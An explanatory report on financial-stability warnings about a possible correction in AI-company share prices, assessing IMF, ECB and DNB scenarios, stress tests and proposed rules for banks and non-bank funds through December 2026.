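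Fitch's world figure is not directly comparable with the IMF's, because Fitch weights countries by the dollar value of their output, while the IMF adjusts for local prices and so gives more weight to fast-growing countries such as India. Fitch's normal forecast for world growth is therefore lower. But a recession in the United States is worse than anything in the other two results.

Each of the three estimates is based on a different hypothetical scenario. They do not form a range of probabilities, and nobody has shown that the middle one is the most likely.

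### What bank stress tests add

In a stress test, supervisors calculate how much capital banks would have left after a deep recession. In the ECB's 2025 test, geopolitical and trade conflicts reduced the EU's GDP by 6.3% over three years. Euro area banks' average core capital ratio fell by four percentage points to 12%, still well above what they need to operate. DNB's test of the largest Dutch banks was similarly reassuring.

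The recession in the ECB's test is several times as deep as the loss in the IMF's AI scenario. If an AI correction affected banks only by weakening the economy, they would very probably cope. This is fairly strong evidence against a repeat of 2008.

Like DNB's test, however, the ECB's test did not start from an AI correction, and it is weak evidence about what would happen if several large funds got into trouble at once. A good result therefore rules out only part of what worries the IMF and DNB.

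### What share prices did after earlier warnings

Official bodies have warned about AI shares for at least two years. In November 2024, the ECB wrote that the stock market's concentration in a few large companies raised concerns about an AI-related bubble. In October 2025, the IMF warned of a "sudden, sharp correction" if the expected returns did not materialise, according to Pakistan Today's *IMF warns of rising odds of ‘disorderly’ global market correction*. The ECB and DNB published warnings the following month.

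The table shows the approximate level of the Nasdaq-100 at the time of each warning and its change from then to 19 November 2026, when the index closed at 26,517.

| Warning | Nasdaq-100 at the time | Change by 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECB, November 2024 | 20,700 | Up 28% |
| IMF, October 2025 | 24,600 | Up 8% |
| ECB, November 2025 | 25,200 | Up 5% |
| DNB, November 2025 | 24,100 to 26,000 during the month | Up 2% to 10% |

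Investors who sold because of these warnings did badly, especially in 2024. Two years of interest on cash would have made up for less than half of the 28% gain they missed. They could have bought back in April 2025, when the index was about 17% lower than on the day of the ECB's warning. But the ECB had not told them when to buy, and by late June the index was at a new high.

President Trump's tariffs set off the market fall of April 2025, and the war in the Middle East set off the one in early 2026, so neither had much to do with AI.

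The 2026 warnings look better so far. In May, DNB warned of a sudden market correction, and in September the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, issued a warning. The Nasdaq-100 then fell by 5.5% in the week to 16 October and by more than 4% in the first 19 days of November.

The October fall resembled what officials had described. 凤凰网 reported that investors were worried about borrowing costs and about whether AI developers would make a profit. Chip makers' shares fell, as did the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, and two Australian data centre companies suspended plans to sell shares to the public. Doubts about AI profits quickly made it harder for AI companies to raise money, a small example of the financing problem that the ECB named as a possible trigger.

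The fall on 5 November is harder to interpret. According to Posttoday's *IMF เตือนหุ้น AI ร่วงหนัก* (2026), the Democrats' gains in the US midterm elections had raised fears of new restrictions on AI and data centres, which added to a worldwide sell-off in technology shares. The prospect of restrictions is bad news about AI companies' future profits, but officials had mostly expected such news to come from weak earnings or cheaper competitors.

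Neither of the falls in autumn 2026 reached 10%, the usual threshold for a correction. In its review of 18 November, the ECB still considered banks well placed to absorb shocks. The falls confirmed the widely held view that AI shares can drop quickly, but they were too small to test whether a large fall would damage the rest of the financial system.

A warning can also have merit even if it comes years too early. In December 1996, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had raised share prices too far. The Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, was then at about 1,300. It passed 5,000 in March 2000 and fell to about 1,100 in October 2002. Investors who sold when Greenspan spoke missed the boom, but they would have lost money by holding on until October 2002.

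### Whether an undated warning can be wrong

Critics of stability warnings argue that a prediction with no date or probability cannot be proved wrong, because forecasters can claim they were right if prices fall and say the correction has not come yet if prices rise.

The frequency of ordinary market falls makes this worse. American shares fall by 10% or more roughly every two years. If such a fall has a 40% chance of starting in any year, someone who knows nothing about markets and predicts one every January has a 78% chance of being right at least once within three years.

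The bodies also warn often. The IMF named an AI-driven correction as a risk again in January 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *IMF forecasts 2026 global GDP growth at 3.3%*, and in the April edition of its *World Economic Outlook* (2026). With the statements by the ECB, DNB and ESMA and the IMF's October report, that makes at least eight warnings in about a year. The longest gap between them was about four months, so any fall in share prices that year would have come soon after a warning.

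Many of the warnings are conditional, which makes them even harder to check. In October 2025, the IMF wrote that high prices were increasing the chance of "disorderly corrections when adverse shocks occur". Such a shock occurred four months later, when war disrupted energy supplies. In April, the IMF reported that markets had so far corrected "in an orderly manner". This is some evidence against the warning, but not strong evidence, since an orderly result is still possible when the chance of disorder is higher.

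Central banks reply that they are trying to make the financial system stronger, not to time the market. A fund that keeps an extra 5% of its assets in cash might give up returns worth 0.2% of its value a year. If that cash would save it from losing 4% of its value in a fire sale, holding it is worthwhile as long as the chance of a fire sale is above 5% a year, even if the fund cannot predict when one will happen.

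This answers the complaint about dates well, but it only partly answers the complaint about probabilities. Protection has drawbacks; for example, a bank that has to hold more capital may lend less. The same fund should hold the cash if the yearly chance is 10% but not if it is 2%, and being told only that a risk is "elevated" does not give it enough information to decide.

Publishing probabilities would help, but checking their accuracy would take a very long time. If a severe crash has a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of having none in 20 years is 12%. If the annual chance is 5%, the figure is 36%. Twenty years without a crash would therefore be little help in judging whether a forecast of 10% or 5% was more accurate. Forecasts of smaller, more common events, such as a 10% fall within a year, are easier to check but less relevant to financial stability.

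An overly precise warning can also be dangerous. If a central bank announced that a crash was likely by March, investors would sell at once and might cause it. When Igan discussed interest rates, she recommended that central banks admit they do not know what will happen, describe several scenarios and explain how they would respond to each, without announcing their exact next step. The IMF's three AI scenarios follow this approach, but they would be more useful with even rough probabilities.

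### What would show that a warning was useful

A good warning identifies the right weakness, even if it doesn't give a date. After a crash, outsiders can compare how the losses spread with what officials had written beforehand. The IMF did poorly on this test before 2008. In April 2006, it wrote that banks had helped make the financial system more resilient by passing credit risk to a wider group of investors. Two years later, losses on such investments were spreading through the system. The IMF's evaluation office concluded in 2011 that the organisation had given few clear warnings.

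The current warnings are specific enough to be proved wrong in the same way. If AI shares halved and only shareholders lost money, the IMF would have been wrong about the importance of circular financing. DNB would have been wrong about complex structures if the Dutch losses were close to the exposures it had already counted.

In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, told Reuters that an AI bust was possible but unlikely to cause a systemic crisis, because companies were not funding the boom with debt. Hyperscalers then borrowed much more, and a year later the IMF listed an AI correction among its three main risks. The IMF changed its view when the evidence changed, which is a reason to take its later warning more seriously than one from a body that raises its level of concern every year.

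The most direct evidence that a warning worked would be a change in what financial firms do. This is difficult to measure because a successful warning can look like a false alarm. If funds hold more cash after hearing from DNB, and AI shares then fall without setting off fire sales, critics may say there was never any danger. The best test would be to compare similar funds during the same fall. If those that had prepared sold fewer assets at low prices than those that had not, the preparation helped. Researchers would still have to show that the funds prepared because of the warning, not because they were already more cautious.

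The British pension fund crisis of September 2022 shows that even a correct warning may achieve little. The Bank of England had examined the funds' use of derivatives in 2018 and identified the danger that they would suddenly need a lot of cash. Four years later, many still did not have enough cash readily available when yields jumped. In March 2023, the Bank recommended that the funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points.

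## What the bodies want done

Most of the official recommendations aim to keep a fall in AI share prices from spreading, by limiting how much investors can borrow, making sure banks and funds have enough capital and cash, and protecting payments from attack. Hardly any of them would bring AI share prices down.

### The recommendations and who could carry them out

Vamvakidis and Wu set out the IMF's three priorities in October. Governments should put their debt on a sustainable path. Regulators should limit leverage in AI, private credit and other non-bank finance, and stop funds from promising quick withdrawals while holding assets that take time to sell. Financial firms should strengthen their cyber defences, for example by reporting incidents better and testing their systems.

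DNB wants banks, insurers and pension funds to keep investing in cyber protection and back-up systems, and to hold regular crisis drills with the energy and telecoms sectors, Gore-Langton reported. The drills make sense because a bank's back-up computers are useless without electricity or a network. It also wants Europe to prepare better for crises and EU countries to integrate their banking and capital markets further, which it said would take "political will and courage".

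The ECB mainly wants macroprudential rules for non-banks. Vujčić argued for them in a speech on 16 November, according to Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026). In the foreword to the ECB's review two days later, he added that governments were overdue to cut their deficits.

| Recommendation | What it should prevent | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
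| Keep bank capital buffers (ECB) | Banks cutting their lending after losses | National authorities and the ECB |
| Limit leverage at funds, and banks' exposure to them (IMF, ECB) | Forced sales, and losses that pass from funds to banks | EU lawmakers and national regulators, or American regulators for American funds |
| Match withdrawal terms to assets (IMF, ECB) | Fire sales when investors leave | EU lawmakers, then national regulators |
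| Reduce public debt (IMF, ECB) | A bond sell-off, and governments that cannot afford to respond | National governments and parliaments |
| Cyber defences, back-ups and drills (IMF, DNB) | An outage that stops payments | Financial firms and their supervisors |
| European crisis planning and closer markets (DNB) | Slow, separate national responses, and missed investment | EU governments and the European Parliament |

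The bodies can do only a small part of this themselves, mostly through DNB's and the ECB's powers over banks. New powers over funds need EU legislation, which the European Commission proposes and the Parliament and national governments must approve.

### Bank capital buffers

Banks have to hold some capital above their permanent minimum, and authorities can release part of this buffer in a crisis. For example, a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted loans might need €10 billion of capital plus a €2 billion buffer. If it loses €2 billion in a recession and the requirement stays at 12%, its remaining €10 billion can support only about €83 billion of loans, so it has to cut its lending by a sixth. If the authority releases the buffer, the bank can keep lending.

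In a speech on 2 December, Vujčić called for EU law to establish the principle of building releasable buffers early, according to Radiocor's *Bce*. Authorities can release only the buffers that banks have already built up, and the law would also make countries' practices more consistent. He wanted to keep limits on household borrowing, such as caps on mortgages relative to income, as permanent safeguards. These limits have little to do with AI, but they would reduce banks' losses if a correction led to higher unemployment.

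The IMF proposed a tool aimed more directly at AI: extra capital and concentration requirements for banks' exposures to the sector and to private credit. Suppose a bank has lent €2 billion to AI companies and loses €300 million of it. With a capital requirement of 12%, the bank holds €240 million against those loans, too little to cover the loss. With a requirement of 18%, it would hold €360 million, enough to absorb the loss without affecting the rest of its business.

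A concentration limit would fill a gap in the existing rules. EU banks generally cannot lend more than 25% of their core capital to one customer or a group of connected customers. A bank could still lend 20% to each of five AI companies, even though weak demand for AI could make all five default together.

The IMF's own stress test gives it a reason to ask for more. In the adverse scenario, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would fall below the capital that regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. This result is less comforting than the European ones, although the IMF's test covers banks worldwide and Vamvakidis and Wu still described the system as resilient overall.

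### Limits on what funds can borrow

National regulators in the EU can already cap the leverage of hedge funds, property funds and other alternative funds. This is their only preventive macroprudential tool for funds, according to the ECB's *Strengthening the macroprudential lens in the regulation of non-bank financial intermediation* (2026), a set of proposals from the euro area's central banks. Regulators have used it for only two groups of funds.

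The first was Irish property funds. In November 2022, Ireland's central bank limited their debt to 60% of their assets and gave existing funds five years to comply. If property prices fall 20%, a fund with €100 million of buildings can still cover €60 million of debt, but not €85 million.

The second group was the funds at the centre of Britain's 2022 pension crisis, many of which are based in Ireland and Luxembourg. Since 2024, both countries have required these funds to be able to withstand a three-percentage-point rise in British yields. The rule is sensible, but it came about a year and a half after the crisis, so regulators can use even a preventive power too late if they wait for proof of the danger.

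Vujčić suggested that authorities consider leverage limits for hedge funds and minimum margins or haircuts on their borrowing. In the earlier example of the basis trade, a minimum haircut of 5% would force the hedge fund to put in $5 million of its own money instead of $2 million, so it would probably make fewer such trades and have more money in reserve when lenders became nervous. However, governments would lose some demand for their bonds while yields are already high.

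### Notice periods and cash requirements for funds

The euro area's central banks want national regulators to have a second preventive tool, for funds whose investors can withdraw money faster than the fund can sell its assets. They expect it to mainly take the form of notice periods.

A €1 billion fund might hold €50 million in cash and the rest in private loans that take two months to sell at a fair price. If investors ask for €150 million back, the fund has to raise €100 million by selling loans. If it must pay at once and can sell only at a 10% discount, it has to sell €111 million of loans and loses €11 million. With 60 days' notice, it has time to find buyers at the full price.

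Where notice periods would not work well, regulators could instead require funds to hold a minimum amount of liquid assets. They would act while weaknesses are building up, because intervening during a crisis could alarm investors. Funds could adopt such measures voluntarily, but their managers have a commercial reason not to, since easy withdrawals attract customers.

Money market funds hold very short-term debt, and many companies use them much like bank accounts. In 2021 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial rules, proposed reforms for these funds, including larger liquidity buffers for those that hold private debt. Europe is behind in applying the reforms. Vujčić wants buffers that are "more usable in times of stress", because managers may avoid using a buffer if a low level would frighten their investors.

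### System-wide stress tests and data on private credit

Unlike the bank stress tests described earlier, a system-wide test also covers how each bank and fund would respond to a shock, and whether those plans are compatible. The Bank of England ran such a test with about 50 firms and published the results in November 2024. Some funds had planned to borrow more in the repo market during a crisis, but the banks they were relying on said they would not lend that much.

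The ECB's proposed test would combine supervisors' models with firms' answers about how they would react. It would cover banks, investment funds, insurers and pension funds, and the markets for government and corporate bonds, derivatives and repo loans. Stock markets are not on the list of key markets. The test could still help assess the risk from AI if its scenario started with a large fall in share prices, since the ECB is mostly worried about what investors would sell next.

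Better data would make these tests more realistic. A German bank and a Dutch insurer might both put money into a private credit fund in Luxembourg, which then lends to a data centre. Each country's supervisor sees one part of the arrangement, and legal barriers often prevent them from sharing what they know. The central banks want to remove those barriers, make funds use standard identification codes, and give private credit funds their own category in regulatory reports. Supervisors could then add up how much European banks and insurers have lent to or invested in the same fund. The central banks argue that sharing data would also spare firms from reporting the same information several times.

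### Parliament's resolution and the state of EU rules

Parliament had already asked for several of these things before the November warnings. On 20 January 2026 it adopted a resolution on financial stability by 491 votes to 83, with 84 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Safeguarding and promoting financial stability amid economic uncertainties* (2026), members noted that non-banks hold more than 40% of the EU financial sector's assets and could endanger stability without sufficient regulation.

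The resolution called for full use of Basel III, the international bank capital rules written after the 2008 crisis, but also for simpler rules, especially for smaller firms. It urged authorities to share data better and encouraged massive investment in cyber resilience. Members wanted tools to measure how much cash firms have to pay out on margin calls in a crisis and asked the Commission to make sure governments follow the EU's budget rules.

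The large majority shows that stricter oversight of non-banks has broad support, but the resolution is not a law and does not oblige the Commission to propose one. Parliament's summary of the resolution does not mention AI. Members were concerned about weaknesses that could make any shock worse, which is a good reason to regulate non-banks even if an AI correction never comes.

EU rules for non-banks have become somewhat stricter since then. Under a directive that took effect in April 2026, funds that mainly make loans can hold assets worth at most 175% of their investors' money if investors can withdraw regularly, or 300% if they cannot. A private credit fund that has €1 billion from investors and allows regular withdrawals can therefore borrow about €750 million. Existing funds have until 2029 to comply.

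The central banks' proposals of May 2026 go further. When DNB (2026) passed them on to Dutch firms, it noted that some would need changes to European law. One proposal concerns funds that operate across borders. If Ireland limited a type of fund, for example, other countries would have to apply the same limit or explain why not. ESMA could tighten national measures that it considered too weak. Without this, managers could avoid a strict regulator by setting up their funds in another country.

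### More market finance and more safeguards

The bodies want Europeans to invest more through funds and markets, and want tighter rules for the funds. DNB hopes that more integrated EU markets will help companies make better use of AI. Vujčić said on 16 November that "Europe needs more market-based finance" because young companies with risky ideas find it hard to borrow from banks. A €1 billion fund that has to keep 10% in cash has €100 million less for those companies, which is a reasonable objection to tighter rules.

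Vujčić said that a larger role for non-banks "must go hand in hand with stronger systemwide safeguards". In the ECB blog post *Macroprudential policy and productivity*, Ryan (2026) likewise called the two "friends not foes". The argument is that investors who are forced to sell in a crisis stop funding new companies just when other money is scarce. The central banks also say that regulators should adapt each measure to the type of fund and weigh its costs for the wider economy.

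How convincing this is depends on the tool. A notice period may increase long-term investment, because a fund that knows when it must pay can keep less cash and own more assets that are slow to sell. A minimum cash requirement has the opposite effect. The central banks' preference for notice periods therefore fits their wish for more investment quite well, although some savers will not want to wait for their money.

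Finance Watch, a Brussels group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, thinks the EU has underestimated the problem. Its head of research, Julia Symon, objected to the belief that financial risks "can simply be spread across the financial sector", according to GlobalCapital's *Non-bank lenders raise ‘spectre’ of risk to stability, warns IMF*. Spreading losses helped in the dot-com crash, when most shareholders had little debt, but some of today's funds borrow heavily.

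### What bank buffers cost

Capital costs a bank more than borrowed money because shareholders expect a higher return than lenders. If a bank has to hold one percentage point more capital against a €1 million business loan, it must replace €10,000 of debt with shareholders' money. If shareholders want 10% and lenders want 3%, that adds about €700 a year to the bank's funding costs, or 0.07% of the loan.

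The cost can be much larger in the short run. A bank that must quickly increase its capital ratio from 12% to 13% and cannot raise new capital has to cut its lending by almost 8%. This is a good argument for increasing requirements slowly while banks are profitable, as they are now, but a weaker one against keeping the buffers they already have.

The ECB's leaders oppose lower requirements for banks. Executive board member Schnabel said in her speech *Resisting deregulation* (2025) that people worried about financial stability now talk about hedge funds, private credit and AI valuations but rarely mention banks. She took this as a sign that the stricter rules had worked. Banks complain that non-banks compete with them under easier rules, and Lagarde answered that Europe should tighten the rules for non-banks instead of lowering standards for banks, according to Reuters' *Europe needs tighter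 regulation of shadow banks, Lagarde says* (2025).

The ECB accepts part of the banks' case. Its Governing Council supports simplifying the rules but asks national authorities to maintain banks' current resilience, according to Newsquawk's *ECB Paper*.

### European rules and American companies

The most serious limitation is that European authorities cannot control how American companies pay for data centres. The EU's cap on loan funds does not apply to an American fund that raises money at home and lends to a data centre in Texas. International agreements do not close this gap. Finadium's *FSB publishes final policy recommendations on NBFI leverage risks* reported that the FSB's recommendations on non-banks' leverage let each country choose its own measures.

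The United States has moved the other way on bank capital. In November 2025, its regulators finalised a looser leverage requirement for the largest banks. They argued that the old one discouraged banks from trading government bonds, which is a fair concern given how fragile bond markets can be. But the change also leaves those banks with less capital to absorb losses.

The euro area's central banks call for global coordination, because a limit that applies only in Europe can push business elsewhere. European rules can still reduce the damage in Europe by limiting how much European banks lend to foreign hedge funds and by making European funds keep enough cash to survive a fall in American shares. A hedge fund could respond to the lending limit by borrowing from an American bank, which would leave the fund just as fragile but move some of the potential losses out of Europe.

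Europe has more influence over American technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to report serious cyber incidents and test their systems. It also lets EU authorities oversee critical suppliers wherever their headquarters are. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

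### What authorities had done by December 2026

Authorities have made the most progress with banks. National authorities on average tightened macroprudential policy in 2025, according to Newsquawk's *European Systemic Risk Board's (ESRB) Annual report*. On 19 November, the ECB (2026) announced that it would keep banks' capital requirements broadly stable for 2027 and focus on their financial and operational resilience. It did not raise banks' overall requirements in response to AI.

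On cybersecurity, the EU already has the incident reporting and testing that the IMF recommends, and the defence plans that the ECB requested from banks were due in October. DNB's call for drills with energy and telecoms companies was less than two weeks old in early December, so it was too early to judge the response.

Progress on non-banks is slower. The April 2026 directive limits private credit funds' borrowing and requires funds to prepare for withdrawals, but Vujčić was still calling for a more complete framework on 2 December. A year earlier, Lagarde told Parliament that the ESRB was prioritising work on model-based, system-wide stress tests, according to Debrecen Sun's *ESRB Chair Christine Lagarde emphasizes system-wide financial stability and regulatory vigilance* (2025). In May 2026, the central banks were still proposing a fuller test that would include firms' own answers.

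The IMF proposed extra capital requirements for AI and private credit exposures only in October, and such rules normally take much longer than that to write. Integrating European banking markets has taken longer still. The Commission proposed a common deposit insurance scheme in 2015, and ten years later governments had not agreed on one, partly because some feared paying for other countries' weak banks.
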